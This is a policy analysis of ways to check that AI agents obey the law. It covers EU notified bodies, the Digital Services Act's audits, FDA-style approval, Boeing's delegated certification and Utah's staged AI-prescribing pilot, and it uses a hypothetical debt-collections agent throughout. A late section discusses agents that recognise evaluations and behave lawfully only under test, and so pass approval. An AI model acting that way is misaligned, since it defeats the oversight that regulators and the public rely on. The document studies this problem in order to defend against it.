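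Annex VII doesn't specify how often audits take place or mention unannounced visits. It also doesn't require the provider to report changes in the law, so the notified body may not notice them until its next audit. A legality mandate could add that requirement.

Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five years for AI in products, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. If the body finds that a system no longer complies, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the fault, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The same article requires an appeal procedure against a notified body's decisions, but it doesn't say who hears the appeal or who may bring one. A provider that has lost its certificate can clearly appeal, but it is unclear whether a debt-advice charity could appeal against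 a certificate the body granted. A legality mandate should settle this, because otherwise only mistaken refusals will reach an appeal.

### Where the reviewer would have to give a legal opinion

Notified bodies already interpret legislation when they decide whether a system meets the AI Act, but the questions there are mostly about engineering and record-keeping. If an agent had to follow debt law, the reviewer could settle some questions by checking facts but would need a lawyer for others.

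| Stage | Question about the collections agent | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the quality system | Did the provider retest the agent by its own deadline after the last change in the law? | Dates in the records |
| Audit of the quality system | Has the provider found all the laws that apply? | Legal opinion |
| Documentation | Does the log show which rule the agent applied to each message? | A sample of logs |
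| Documentation | Which country's time limit governs the debt of someone who has moved? | Legal opinion |
| The reviewer's own tests | Did the agent call outside permitted hours? | A clock and a short statute |
| The reviewer's own tests | Is a polite Friday deadline undue pressure on a debtor who is ill? | Legal opinion, on which lawyers may differ |
| Surveillance | Does a new judgment make an approved type of message illegal? | Legal opinion |

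A notified body's opinion on undue pressure would not bind any court, but it would determine whether the agent could be sold in every member state or in none. If two notified bodies read the same national law differently, a provider would go to the more lenient one.

The notified body could hire a law firm in each country. Under Article 33, it remains fully responsible for any parts of an assessment it subcontracts, and it can subcontract them only with the provider's agreement. Requiring agreement is reasonable for a testing laboratory that will see trade secrets, but for legal opinions it would let the provider veto a firm known for taking the debtor's side.

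The notified body has two better options. It could state its legal assumptions in the certificate, since Annex VII allows conditions. One assumption might be that three messages a week to a healthy debtor are not undue pressure in country B, and the certificate would lapse for that country if a court decided otherwise. The notified body could also ask someone with more authority. In medical device reviews, it sometimes needs an opinion from the European Medicines Agency or another authority before deciding. A legality mandate could likewise have it put open questions of debt law to each country's consumer authority and follow the answer.

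### Designation and the Annex XIV codes

An organisation becomes a notified body by applying to the notifying authority of its member state. Article 31 requires it to be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, to avoid consultancy that would compromise its independence, to carry liability insurance and to have competent staff. Applicants usually prove their competence through accreditation, a formal attestation from a national accreditation body. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers the product certification standard EN ISO/IEC 17065 for work under Annex VII, because the Annex VII procedure covers a product's documentation as well as a management system. After its own check, the notifying authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and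 two months if it relied on other evidence.

A notified body's designation covers only certain types of system. The European Union's amending regulation added Annex XIV, a list of 22 codes that applicants use to specify what they are competent to assess.

| Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP (11 codes) | AI in products, with one code for each product law in Annex I, Section A |
| AIB (3 codes) | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
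| AIH (8 codes) | Underlying technology, such as expert systems, machine learning on text or audio, and generative AI |

The last technology code, AIH 0401, covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". This is the only place the list mentions agents, and the code's boundary is unclear. The collections agent runs on a language model, which puts it under AIH 0301 for generative AI, so one could argue that it isn't a technology "not covered by other codes". A cautious provider would look for a notified body that holds both codes.

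According to the regulation's recitals, the technology codes apply together with a product or biometric code. A body designated for the collections agent would therefore need AIB 0203, for emotion recognition, and the codes for the agent's technology. If the agent did not analyse voices, no combination of codes would fit, because none covers debt collection or any other use outside biometrics and products.

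None of the 22 codes covers legal competence. Article 31 requires a notified body to have legal staff, alongside technical and scientific staff, but the knowledge it requires concerns AI systems, data and the Act's requirements. A body could comply without employing anyone who has practised consumer law. The Commission can add codes by delegated act in response to technical progress or new scientific evidence. Knowledge of country B's debt law is neither a type of AI system nor a technical advance, so the legislature, rather than the Commission, would probably have to create codes for legal competence. These would need to specify the country as well as the field of law.

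Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices or lifts can temporarily assess the AI in those products without a designation under the AI Act, on the conditions described earlier. A recital sets this period at 18 months from 27 July 2026, and Article 43(3) requires the bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The article doesn't say whether a body that has applied on time may continue while it waits for an answer, which matters because the high-risk rules for AI in products only start to apply on 2 August 2028, six months after the deadline. To speed up the process, a body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once, and where a product law provides for it, a single application can cover both that law and the AI Act. Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes a similar plan to extend the scope of existing product bodies to AI on application.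 None of these measures would provide reviewers for an agent that isn't part of a product.

### How many bodies exist

Few if any bodies appear to have been designated under the AI Act. The Commission must publish a list of them and keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 35*), but the announcements so far concern accreditation, an earlier step. DEKRA, a German testing company, says it was the first to obtain accreditation under the Act, which the Dutch accreditation council granted for biometric systems. The same council gave the British certifier BSI a temporary accreditation for biometric systems on 24 March 2026, according to BSI (2026).

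Some member states may not be ready to designate notified bodies, and an applicant in a country without a working notifying authority has nowhere to apply. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows the Act's implementation, counted nine member states with clear arrangements for national authorities, twelve with partly clear arrangements and six with unclear ones.

Medical devices suggest how quickly the number of notified bodies might grow. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the association of the bodies that review such devices, lists 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. These bodies started with decades of experience under earlier device laws, which reviewers of AI agents' legal compliance would lack. The work may also concentrate in a few bodies. At the end of 2025, the association's 41 designated members had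 issued 17,260 certificates under the current device regulations, but two had issued more than 1,000 each and 33 had issued fewer than 300 each. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the association warned a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" the AI Act.

### How long a review would take

The AI Act sets no time limits for notified bodies, but device law has a new regulation that sets maximum times and applies from 25 February 2027. *EU Implements New Rules On Uniform Procedural Requirements For Notified Body Assessments* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) gives these times.

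| Activity | First certification | Change after certification |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the application and signing the contract, or reviewing the planned change | 30 days | 30 days |
| Auditing the quality management system | 120 days | 90 days for any further assessment |
| Verifying the product | 90 days | (included above) |
| Deciding and issuing the certificate or supplement | 20 days | 20 days |

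A first certification takes up to 260 days, or eight and a half months, if the body carries out its activities one after another. The limit falls to 170 days if the body verifies the product while it audits the company. These limits exclude time the manufacturer spends answering questions or correcting faults and time another authority spends preparing an opinion, so the real duration can be much longer. The regulation also requires bodies to warn the manufacturer when estimated costs rise by more than 10%, and to report the duration and cost of their reviews.

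The limit for reviewing a change is 140 days. A provider that releases a version of its agent every two weeks would finish ten more in that time. Most software updates don't affect a device's compliance with safety requirements, but almost any change to a language model could affect how it words a threat. The provider would presumably save up its changes and submit them once or twice a year. This delay is tolerable for new features but bad for corrections. If the provider discovers in May that the agent threatens people over expired debts, it should be able to install the correction the same day and have the body review it afterwards.

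### Reviewers whom the client chooses and pays

Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants must hire a private auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants there (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

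Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. In response, the plants cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Because the researchers introduced the main changes together, the experiment can't show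 how much each contributed.

Annex VII includes none of them. A legality mandate could require providers to pay into a fund from which the market surveillance authority hires a notified body at random. But random selection requires enough accredited bodies to choose from. If a provider knows there are only two, it can guess who will review it for the next ten years.

Repeating the measurements is harder. Suppose a reviewer examines 3,000 risky test messages from the collections agent and reports 30 as illegal, but lets another 60 illegal ones pass to please its client. A second team that re-examines 300 of the messages at random will find about six of those 60. With pollution readings, six clear discrepancies would be damning. But if competent lawyers disagree about a fifth of risky messages, the two teams will also differ on about 60 of the 300 for innocent reasons.

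Innocent disagreements should split evenly, about 30 each way, whereas a biased reviewer's errors all favour the provider. That bias would make the split about 36 to 30 in one review, which could easily be chance. Over twenty reviews by the same body, the split would be about 720 to 600, which would very rarely happen by chance. An authority could therefore catch a body that is consistently lenient on open terms, but not in time to stop any particular certificate. On calling hours or expired debts, where lawyers agree, a single check would be enough.

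### Breast implants and what a reviewer has to look for

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its approved documentation. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and design file. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying, and never ordered tests of finished implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of an unusually high number of ruptures.

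Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body must do. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court held that the device law then in force imposed no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but that a notified body with evidence that a device may not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that a notified body's role is to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients can claim damages from it. German courts then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to other women.

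In response, the current device regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII does not. It is stricter than the old device law in requiring the notified body to run its own tests when the provider's are unsatisfactory, but a provider committing fraud will submit satisfactory tests. A company could repeat PIP's fraud with an agent by showing the notified body one version and selling lenders another. An unannounced check would be cheap, since the body could open an account as a lender and compare the agent it gets with the certified one.

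If courts read Annex VII as they read the device directive, a notified body's duty to investigate will grow when warning signs reach it. For the collections agent, these would be complaints, court judgments and fines. Debtors usually don't know that a notified body exists, and complain to the lender, a charity or a consumer authority. A legality mandate should therefore require the provider and the authorities to forward such complaints to the body that certified the agent. This would improve the body's audits and make it difficult for the body to claim later that it had no reason to investigate.

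### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is the nearest case of private auditors judging open-ended legal duties rather than measurable things such as pollution and silicone. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year or have audited it for more than ten consecutive years, and the audit fee must not depend on the result.

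The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. A negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors found that platforms met many of the duties, but several large services received a negative overall opinion. The platforms had chosen and paid these auditors, who were evidently still willing to fail them on at least one duty. This is more encouraging than the readings from Gujarat.

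The auditors lacked an agreed way to judge compliance with the vaguer duties. The Act doesn't specify how much a measure must reduce a risk to count as effective, or how quickly a platform must answer a notice to be "timely". There was hardly any case law and no body of earlier audits to compare with. Under the Commission's detailed audit rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor can challenge those benchmarks but has little to replace them with. Two auditors can also apply different benchmarks to the same duty, so a reader can't safely compare the results for two platforms.

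The provider of the collections agent could define undue pressure as more than three messages a week. A reviewer with no benchmark of its own would count the messages, find that the agent never sent more than three a week, and certify it, including its conduct towards the woman in hospital. For the review to add anything to self-assessment, the benchmark has to come from outside the provider, whether from the legislature, a consumer authority or a growing record of published decisions by reviewers and courts. Audits under the Digital Services Act are published with some redactions, so such a record can develop there, but Annex VII doesn't require anyone to publish the reviewer's reasons.

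### Licensed private verifiers in the United States

Some American proposals would have governments license private reviewers and leave much of the detail to them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find cheaper ways of achieving those outcomes.

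California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have created a voluntary version of this review. The state would have designated private organisations to certify AI developers, based on each organisation's plan for auditing developers and staying independent of the industry. A certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate. Legislators in other states have since proposed similar schemes for "independent verification organisations", but none is known to be in operation. At the federal level, the VET AI Act would only have a government agency write voluntary guidelines for outside auditors, and Congress had not enacted it by August 2026.

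Competition could bring in specialists that the EU's codes do not cover, such as a verifier staffed by consumer lawyers. As in Gujarat, the risk comes from letting developers choose the verifier. Where the certificate also protects them from lawsuits, they will pay for the verifier most likely to grant it. Hadfield and Clark would have the government monitor results and withdraw licences from verifiers that fall short. That requires a result the government can measure, such as the number of injuries. Illegal pressure on debtors mostly goes unreported, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for a long time.

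### Access and publication at Anthropic and OpenAI

Annex VII gives a reviewer a legal right to evidence and the power to withhold a certificate. In late 2026, two AI companies gave outside evaluators a different combination of rights and powers by contract.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that six people from the non-profit METR would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and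 ask for a delay.

Staff-like access is better than anything in Annex VII for finding what a company left out of its file. A reviewer who can read internal messages may learn that engineers removed a filter because lenders complained about it. Publication also lets other experts check the reasoning. But evaluators can't stop a release, and they depend on access that the company chose to grant, whereas bank examiners have access by statute.

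Redactions can weaken a report considerably, as they did with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research progress. A legality mandate that adopted this model should allow redactions for trade secrets and personal data, and require the reviewer to say which conclusions rest on the missing evidence. There would be little reason to redact the collections agent's test messages, which a consumer lawyer would most want to read, since the debtors are simulated.

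## Approval by a public authority before deployment

Under government pre-approval, a public authority can block a release, which the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do, and a rejected provider has no other reviewer to turn to. No known approval scheme tests whether an AI agent obeys the law, except those for self-driving vehicles. The evidence therefore has to come from drugs, weapons, aircraft and a small prescribing experiment in Utah.

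### Proof, silence and conditions

US drug law is the usual model for this route. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving the most capable AI models, describes how an American company in 1937 sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In response, Congress in 1938 required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse.

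Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA let 60 days pass without objecting to its application. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed thalidomide in the early 1960s, delayed it by repeatedly finding the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries, Congress amended the law in 1962. The FDA now has 180 days to review an application, companies must prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and they can't sell it without approval even if the FDA doesn't respond in time.

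When an overworked authority doesn't answer an application in time, treating the agent as approved lets unexamined agents onto the market, while making the provider wait delays lawful ones. The AI Act allows tacit approval in one case. A provider may test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions if the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, unless national law rules this out. That is tolerable for a limited test, but it would be a poor rule for releasing a collections agent that makes a million contacts a year.

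Approval also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Suppose the law allows illegal pressure in at most 2% of risky contacts, and a test of 300 such contacts finds six illegal messages. The measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. Under self-assessment, the agent would stay on the market, because a market surveillance authority that wanted to withdraw it couldn't prove from this test that it exceeds the limit. If the agent needed approval, the provider would have to prove that it stays within the limit, and the same test would not be enough to get it onto the market.

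A notified body can demand more evidence too, but it has to certify a system that meets the written requirements. An approval authority usually has more discretion and can attach conditions that suit the case. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out that approval gives the FDA control over how a company markets a drug to doctors and the public. An authority could similarly approve the collections agent only for country A and for debts less than three years old, on condition that a lawyer reads doubtful messages.

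Conditions of approval leave a gap if they bind only the provider. American doctors, for example, may prescribe an approved drug for uses that the FDA never approved. A lender could likewise use an agent on old debts when it was approved only for recent ones. A legality mandate should therefore bind both the provider and the deployer to the conditions.

The FDA requires full approval for the riskiest medical devices but only clearance for most devices of moderate risk. For clearance, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route is dangerous when a small change, such as removing an agent's filter for threats of court action, can matter a great deal, though it would appeal to developers who release a new version every two weeks. Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. This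 would work better for an agent, provided the plan lists the safeguards that no update may weaken.

### When the drug model transfers

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed to the next step, such as selling the product. The veto gives the regulator influence over the tests, because a firm that needs approval will run them the way the regulator wants.

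Requiring approval before deployment also changes how companies behave between applications. A drug company makes much of its profit from new products, so it has good reason not to mislead an agency that will soon judge the next one. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with AI, where rich companies can treat fines as a routine expense. It adds that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The same may be true of collections agents. Nobody has good figures on how often they break the law, and a provider that needed such figures for approval would collect them. The effect on honesty should be strong for a company that releases several agents a year, but weak for a small provider with one product and no plans for another.

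Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval workable for drugs and consider whether the most advanced AI models meet them. The conditions also apply to the collections agent, although it is a different kind of product.

| Condition | New drugs | The collections agent |
|---|---|---|
| The authority can identify the product | A molecule stays the same | The provider changes it every two weeks, and a lender can change its behaviour with one instruction |
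| The authority can find the companies | Development is expensive, and companies seek patents | A small company can build an agent on somebody else's model |
| Tests can measure the harm | Researchers have studied liver damage for decades | Illegal calling hours are easy to count, undue pressure is not |
| The authority can see the testing | Companies register drugs before human trials, which take place in clinics | A provider can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight and submit the best batch |
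| Unapproved products are hard to hide | Insurers and pharmacies deal in recognised products | A debtor can't tell whether an agent has approval |

Some of these gaps are easy to close. A public register would let debtors look up an agent, and the law could require providers to register each test before running it, so they can't discard bad results. *Certified Safe* proposes something similar for large models. During training, the regulator lists the requirements the model must meet, and the developer plans an experiment for each one. For the collections agent, the list could also specify legal assumptions, such as how many messages a week to a seriously ill debtor count as undue pressure. *Certified Safe* names writing a specific and comprehensive list as one of the main difficulties.

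Harm is easier to measure under a legality mandate than under the scheme that Carpenter and Ezell examine. They worry that advanced AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined, and recall that banks' stress tests before 2008 didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Legislatures have already written down what counts as a violation, though lawyers may disagree about borderline cases. An agent may still break the law in a way that no tester thought of.

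When the state buys AI agents for government use, it knows which agents it is buying and who supplies them, so hidden products and unknown companies are less of a problem. But the harm is much harder to measure, because what matters most is how the agent responds to a seriously illegal order, which may come once in twenty years or never.

### Where the AI Act already has public assessors

When police, immigration or asylum authorities use biometrics, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. This is usually the authority that supervises data protection, or another that meets similar guarantees of independence. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. The supplier therefore can't choose who reviews a system that a police force wants to use to recognise faces in a crowd.

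Assessment by a public authority is required only for biometric systems, and even then a supplier that has applied a complete set of harmonised standards may assess itself, including when the customer is the police. Systems that help detectives judge whether evidence is reliable, or help officials decide asylum claims, are high-risk, but their suppliers assess them. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A public authority would therefore never assess most of the government agents that worry supporters of a legality mandate.

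The authority would also have to supervise a system it had approved. If the system later misidentified people, the authority would have to admit a mistake in order to withdraw it. A drafter could assign approval and supervision to separate departments, or let a second authority order a withdrawal.

The European Union's 2026 amendments appear to give the Commission a larger role. According to a recital of the amending regulation, the Commission is responsible for assessing, before sale, the systems that the AI Office supervises and that need third-party review. The AI Office supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, as well as most systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, but not those for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice.

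Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for the assessments and tests, but the Commission "shall entrust" them to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw this delegation immediately if a body does the job badly. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly.

Suppose a large AI company sold a collections agent that was built on its own model and inferred debtors' emotions from their voices. Without a complete set of standards, the company would have to apply to the Commission. Under the new article, the Commission would apparently then pick the notified body, although the Commission's published text of Article 43 still lets a provider choose any of them. If the Commission does pick, the company would no longer choose its reviewer but would still pay it. Auditors in Gujarat were so lenient because their clients both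 chose and paid them. Either way, a notified body's staff would examine the agent, and officials would mostly supervise them.

### When the state approves its own agents

Suppose that country A's tax office buys the collections agent to recover unpaid taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues most want approval before deployment when the government will use the agent, but here the applicant and the approving authority both belong to the state. A minister who needs the revenue may also control the authority's budget or appoint its head.

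A government could put pressure on the authority without ordering it to approve an agent. Government lawyers could issue an opinion that a doubtful practice is legal, and the authority might feel bound to test the agent against that opinion. In 2002, lawyers at the US Department of Justice advised that brutal methods of interrogation were lawful. An agent that followed their reading of the law would have passed a test based on that advice, which the department later withdrew.

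Article 46 of the AI Act also lets police forces put a high-risk system into service without a completed assessment or prior authorisation in urgent cases involving public security or an imminent threat to life, as long as they request authorisation during or promptly after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. Discarding the results works if a search has only produced a list of names, but it can't undo an unlawful arrest.

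States have reviewed the legality of their own weapons for decades. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty covers weapons that a state buys as well as those it develops, so an importing state can't rely solely on a review by the manufacturer's country. The United States never joined the treaty but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s.

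The Protocol leaves the procedure to each state. British military lawyers conduct the reviews in the United Kingdom, while Sweden uses a panel that includes medical and technical experts. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the usual estimate is that only about 20 have a regular review procedure. Others may review weapons without announcing it. States don't have to publish their reviews, and few do, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers have rejected a weapon or whether ministries heeded them.

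The weapons review also has a weakness as a precedent for AI agents, because it normally focuses on a weapon's expected use. A soldier can commit a crime with almost any weapon, so the reviewer doesn't have to examine every possible misuse. This is sensible for a rifle because the soldier can refuse an illegal order. An agent that replaces the soldier has to refuse illegal orders itself, so its reviewer mainly needs to test whether it does.

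The authority that approves government agents should therefore be outside the chain of command, and preferably outside the executive. Data protection authorities come closest in the EU, because EU law guarantees their independence, though they would need expertise in criminal and constitutional law. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that Congress approve major deployments one at a time, which would give the decision to elected representatives from more than one party. However, legislators can't run thousands of tests, and a majority loyal to the president may not want to. An independent body could run the tests and publish as much of the results as security allows, and the legislature could then vote on whether to approve the deployment.

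### How approval became self-assessment at Boeing

*Certified Safe* bases its scheme mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve each type of aircraft. It calls the process remarkably successful because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024. That count excludes deaths abroad in aircraft the FAA had approved, including the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in 2019.

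The FAA had never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to make many of the compliance findings on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees decided whether parts of the aircraft met the FAA's requirements, while Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

The 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down without the pilot's command, based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing first said the software could move a control surface on the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, engineers raised this to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change or grasp what it meant. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software repeatedly. In 2020, a US House committee investigation concluded that Boeing had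 withheld crucial information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight.

A public authority that approves AI agents would probably be under pressure to delegate the work to providers, because AI companies pay specialists far more than governments do. For a debt-collection agent, the authority might let the provider run the tests, then let the provider's lawyers decide which messages were illegal, and finally check only that the paperwork was complete. This would be worse than open self-assessment, because the approval would still officially come from the government and lenders would believe that the state had examined the agent.

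An authority can reasonably delegate some tests to the provider, such as those for calling hours, as long as it repeats a few of them itself. It should keep the tests for grave offences and the decisions that depend on judgement, such as what counts as undue pressure. Congress set similar limits in December 2020. It gave the FAA control over which company employees may act for the agency, and barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react. Providers of AI agents would also need to tell the authority about every change to a safeguard, however small they think it is.

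### Delay, liberty and the power to refuse

Opponents of approval object first to the delay. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back an advanced model could do even more harm than holding back a medical treatment, because a model can speed up work across the whole economy. It adds that large companies can afford lawyers and a late launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't.

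Delay is a strong objection to requiring approval for general-purpose models, but a weaker one to requiring it for an agent with a single use. If country B takes a year to approve the collections agent, doctors and programmers can keep using the underlying model. A legality mandate should therefore license particular uses. The cost to small companies is a better objection, though approval itself accounts for only part of that cost. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the expense of drug approval comes from the experiments before the decision. A provider that assessed its own agent honestly would need to run many of the same tests that approval would require.

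Delay can also harm the people whom the law protects. Suppose human debt collectors apply illegal pressure in 3% of risky contacts and the agent would do so in 1%. With 10,000 risky contacts a year, each year of waiting means 200 more illegal contacts. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because they may face a scandal if they approve a bad agent, but nobody will identify the debtors harmed by a delay. Requiring the authority to publish its waiting times and to compare the agents under review with human collectors would make this harm easier to see.

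Others object to requiring permission at all. R Street, a free-market think tank, discusses pre-market approval as part of an "onslaught" of algorithmic regulation in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. The concern about liberty is most serious if the rule covers private computers. Someone who runs an agent at home to answer letters would need a licence, and the state could enforce that only by monitoring what people do with their own machines. Limiting the duty to organisations that deploy agents in listed uses avoids most of this problem, but would miss a criminal who runs an agent privately.

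A public authority could abuse its power to approve agents. For example, it could reject an agent that helps people appeal against tax demands, on the ground that it sometimes gives wrong legal advice, but approve a similar agent that works for the tax office. A scheme meant to protect people from lawless government would then help the government control its critics. Published criteria, written reasons and a fast appeal to a court would limit this risk. No minister controls all notified bodies, and for private agents that advantage may matter more than a public authority's stronger powers.

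### An agent that behaves for the test

These safeguards all concern the authority, and none of them helps if the agent obeys the law only during testing. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that training teaches advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, the model showed more signs than before of recognising evaluations.

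Approval can slightly raise the share of henchmen among agents. Suppose 10% of applicants are henchmen that recognise every test and therefore pass. The other 90% are law-following, but a fifth of them fail because of honest mistakes. Of every 100 applicants, 10 henchmen and 72 law-following agents are approved. Henchmen then make up about 12% of approved agents, compared with 10% of applicants, and all of them have the state's permission. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the henchmen would recognise those too.

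An authority could also gather evidence by looking inside the model, though Carpenter and Ezell treat the value of such methods for large models as an open question. It could replay real conversations with debtors, which are harder for the agent to recognise as tests than invented ones. Or it could let the agent work on a small scale and watch what it does.

Drug regulators let a company give a drug to a few healthy people first, then to larger groups of patients, before deciding whether to allow general sale. Companies are less reliable about completing studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. A company that already has permission gains little by finishing such a study, so an authority that wants the later evidence should make permission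 expire unless the company provides it.

### Utah's staged permission for AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system selects only from pre-approved treatments applied to the skin, serves only adults, and doesn't treat severe acne. The company's account of the three stages, reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), appears below with a possible equivalent for the collections agent.

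| Stage | Acne prescriptions | Collections agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For the first 100 patients, two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it | A lawyer approves every risky message before the agent sends it |
| 2 | For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes and a physician reviews every case afterwards | The agent sends the messages and a lawyer reads every risky one afterwards |
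| 3 | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with an escalation or side effect | A lawyer reads a sample, and every message that leads to a complaint |

Accounts of the later reviews differ. ABC News reports at least weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly reviews of a 10% sample in the third, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews followed by weekly samples. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The company therefore can't advance if the state doesn't respond, and the state can learn from real patients before many of them depend on the system.

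The samples are small. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, it would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement in 100 cases. If the true figure were 96%, close to what Nolla reports from earlier use, it would miss that mark about one time in five. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. With 500 such patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. Samples of this size may be enough for acne cream. The collections agent has about 10,000 risky contacts a year, or 100 every four days, so its authority could easily ask for 3,000, which would take under four months.

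In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may renew drugs in that class without that check. An authority could copy this by counting an agent's checked actions separately for each country and type of violation. Otherwise, thousands of lawful messages about recent debts in country A would qualify the agent to pursue old debts in country B.

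Sampling in the last stage is better at finding repeated violations than rare ones. If 40 of the year's risky messages contain the same illegal threat and a lawyer reads a random tenth of all the risky messages, the chance of missing every instance is about 1.5%. If only five contain it, the chance is 59%. For grave acts such as impersonating a bailiff, the agent should therefore permanently need a human's approval or lack the means to commit them.

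The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for twelve months, grants "regulatory mitigation only" and states that Utah does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI. Utah suspends certain rules for the pilot, whereas a legality mandate would require the agent to show that it follows the rules. The pilot is therefore a model for the procedure but offers little guidance on how to judge legality.

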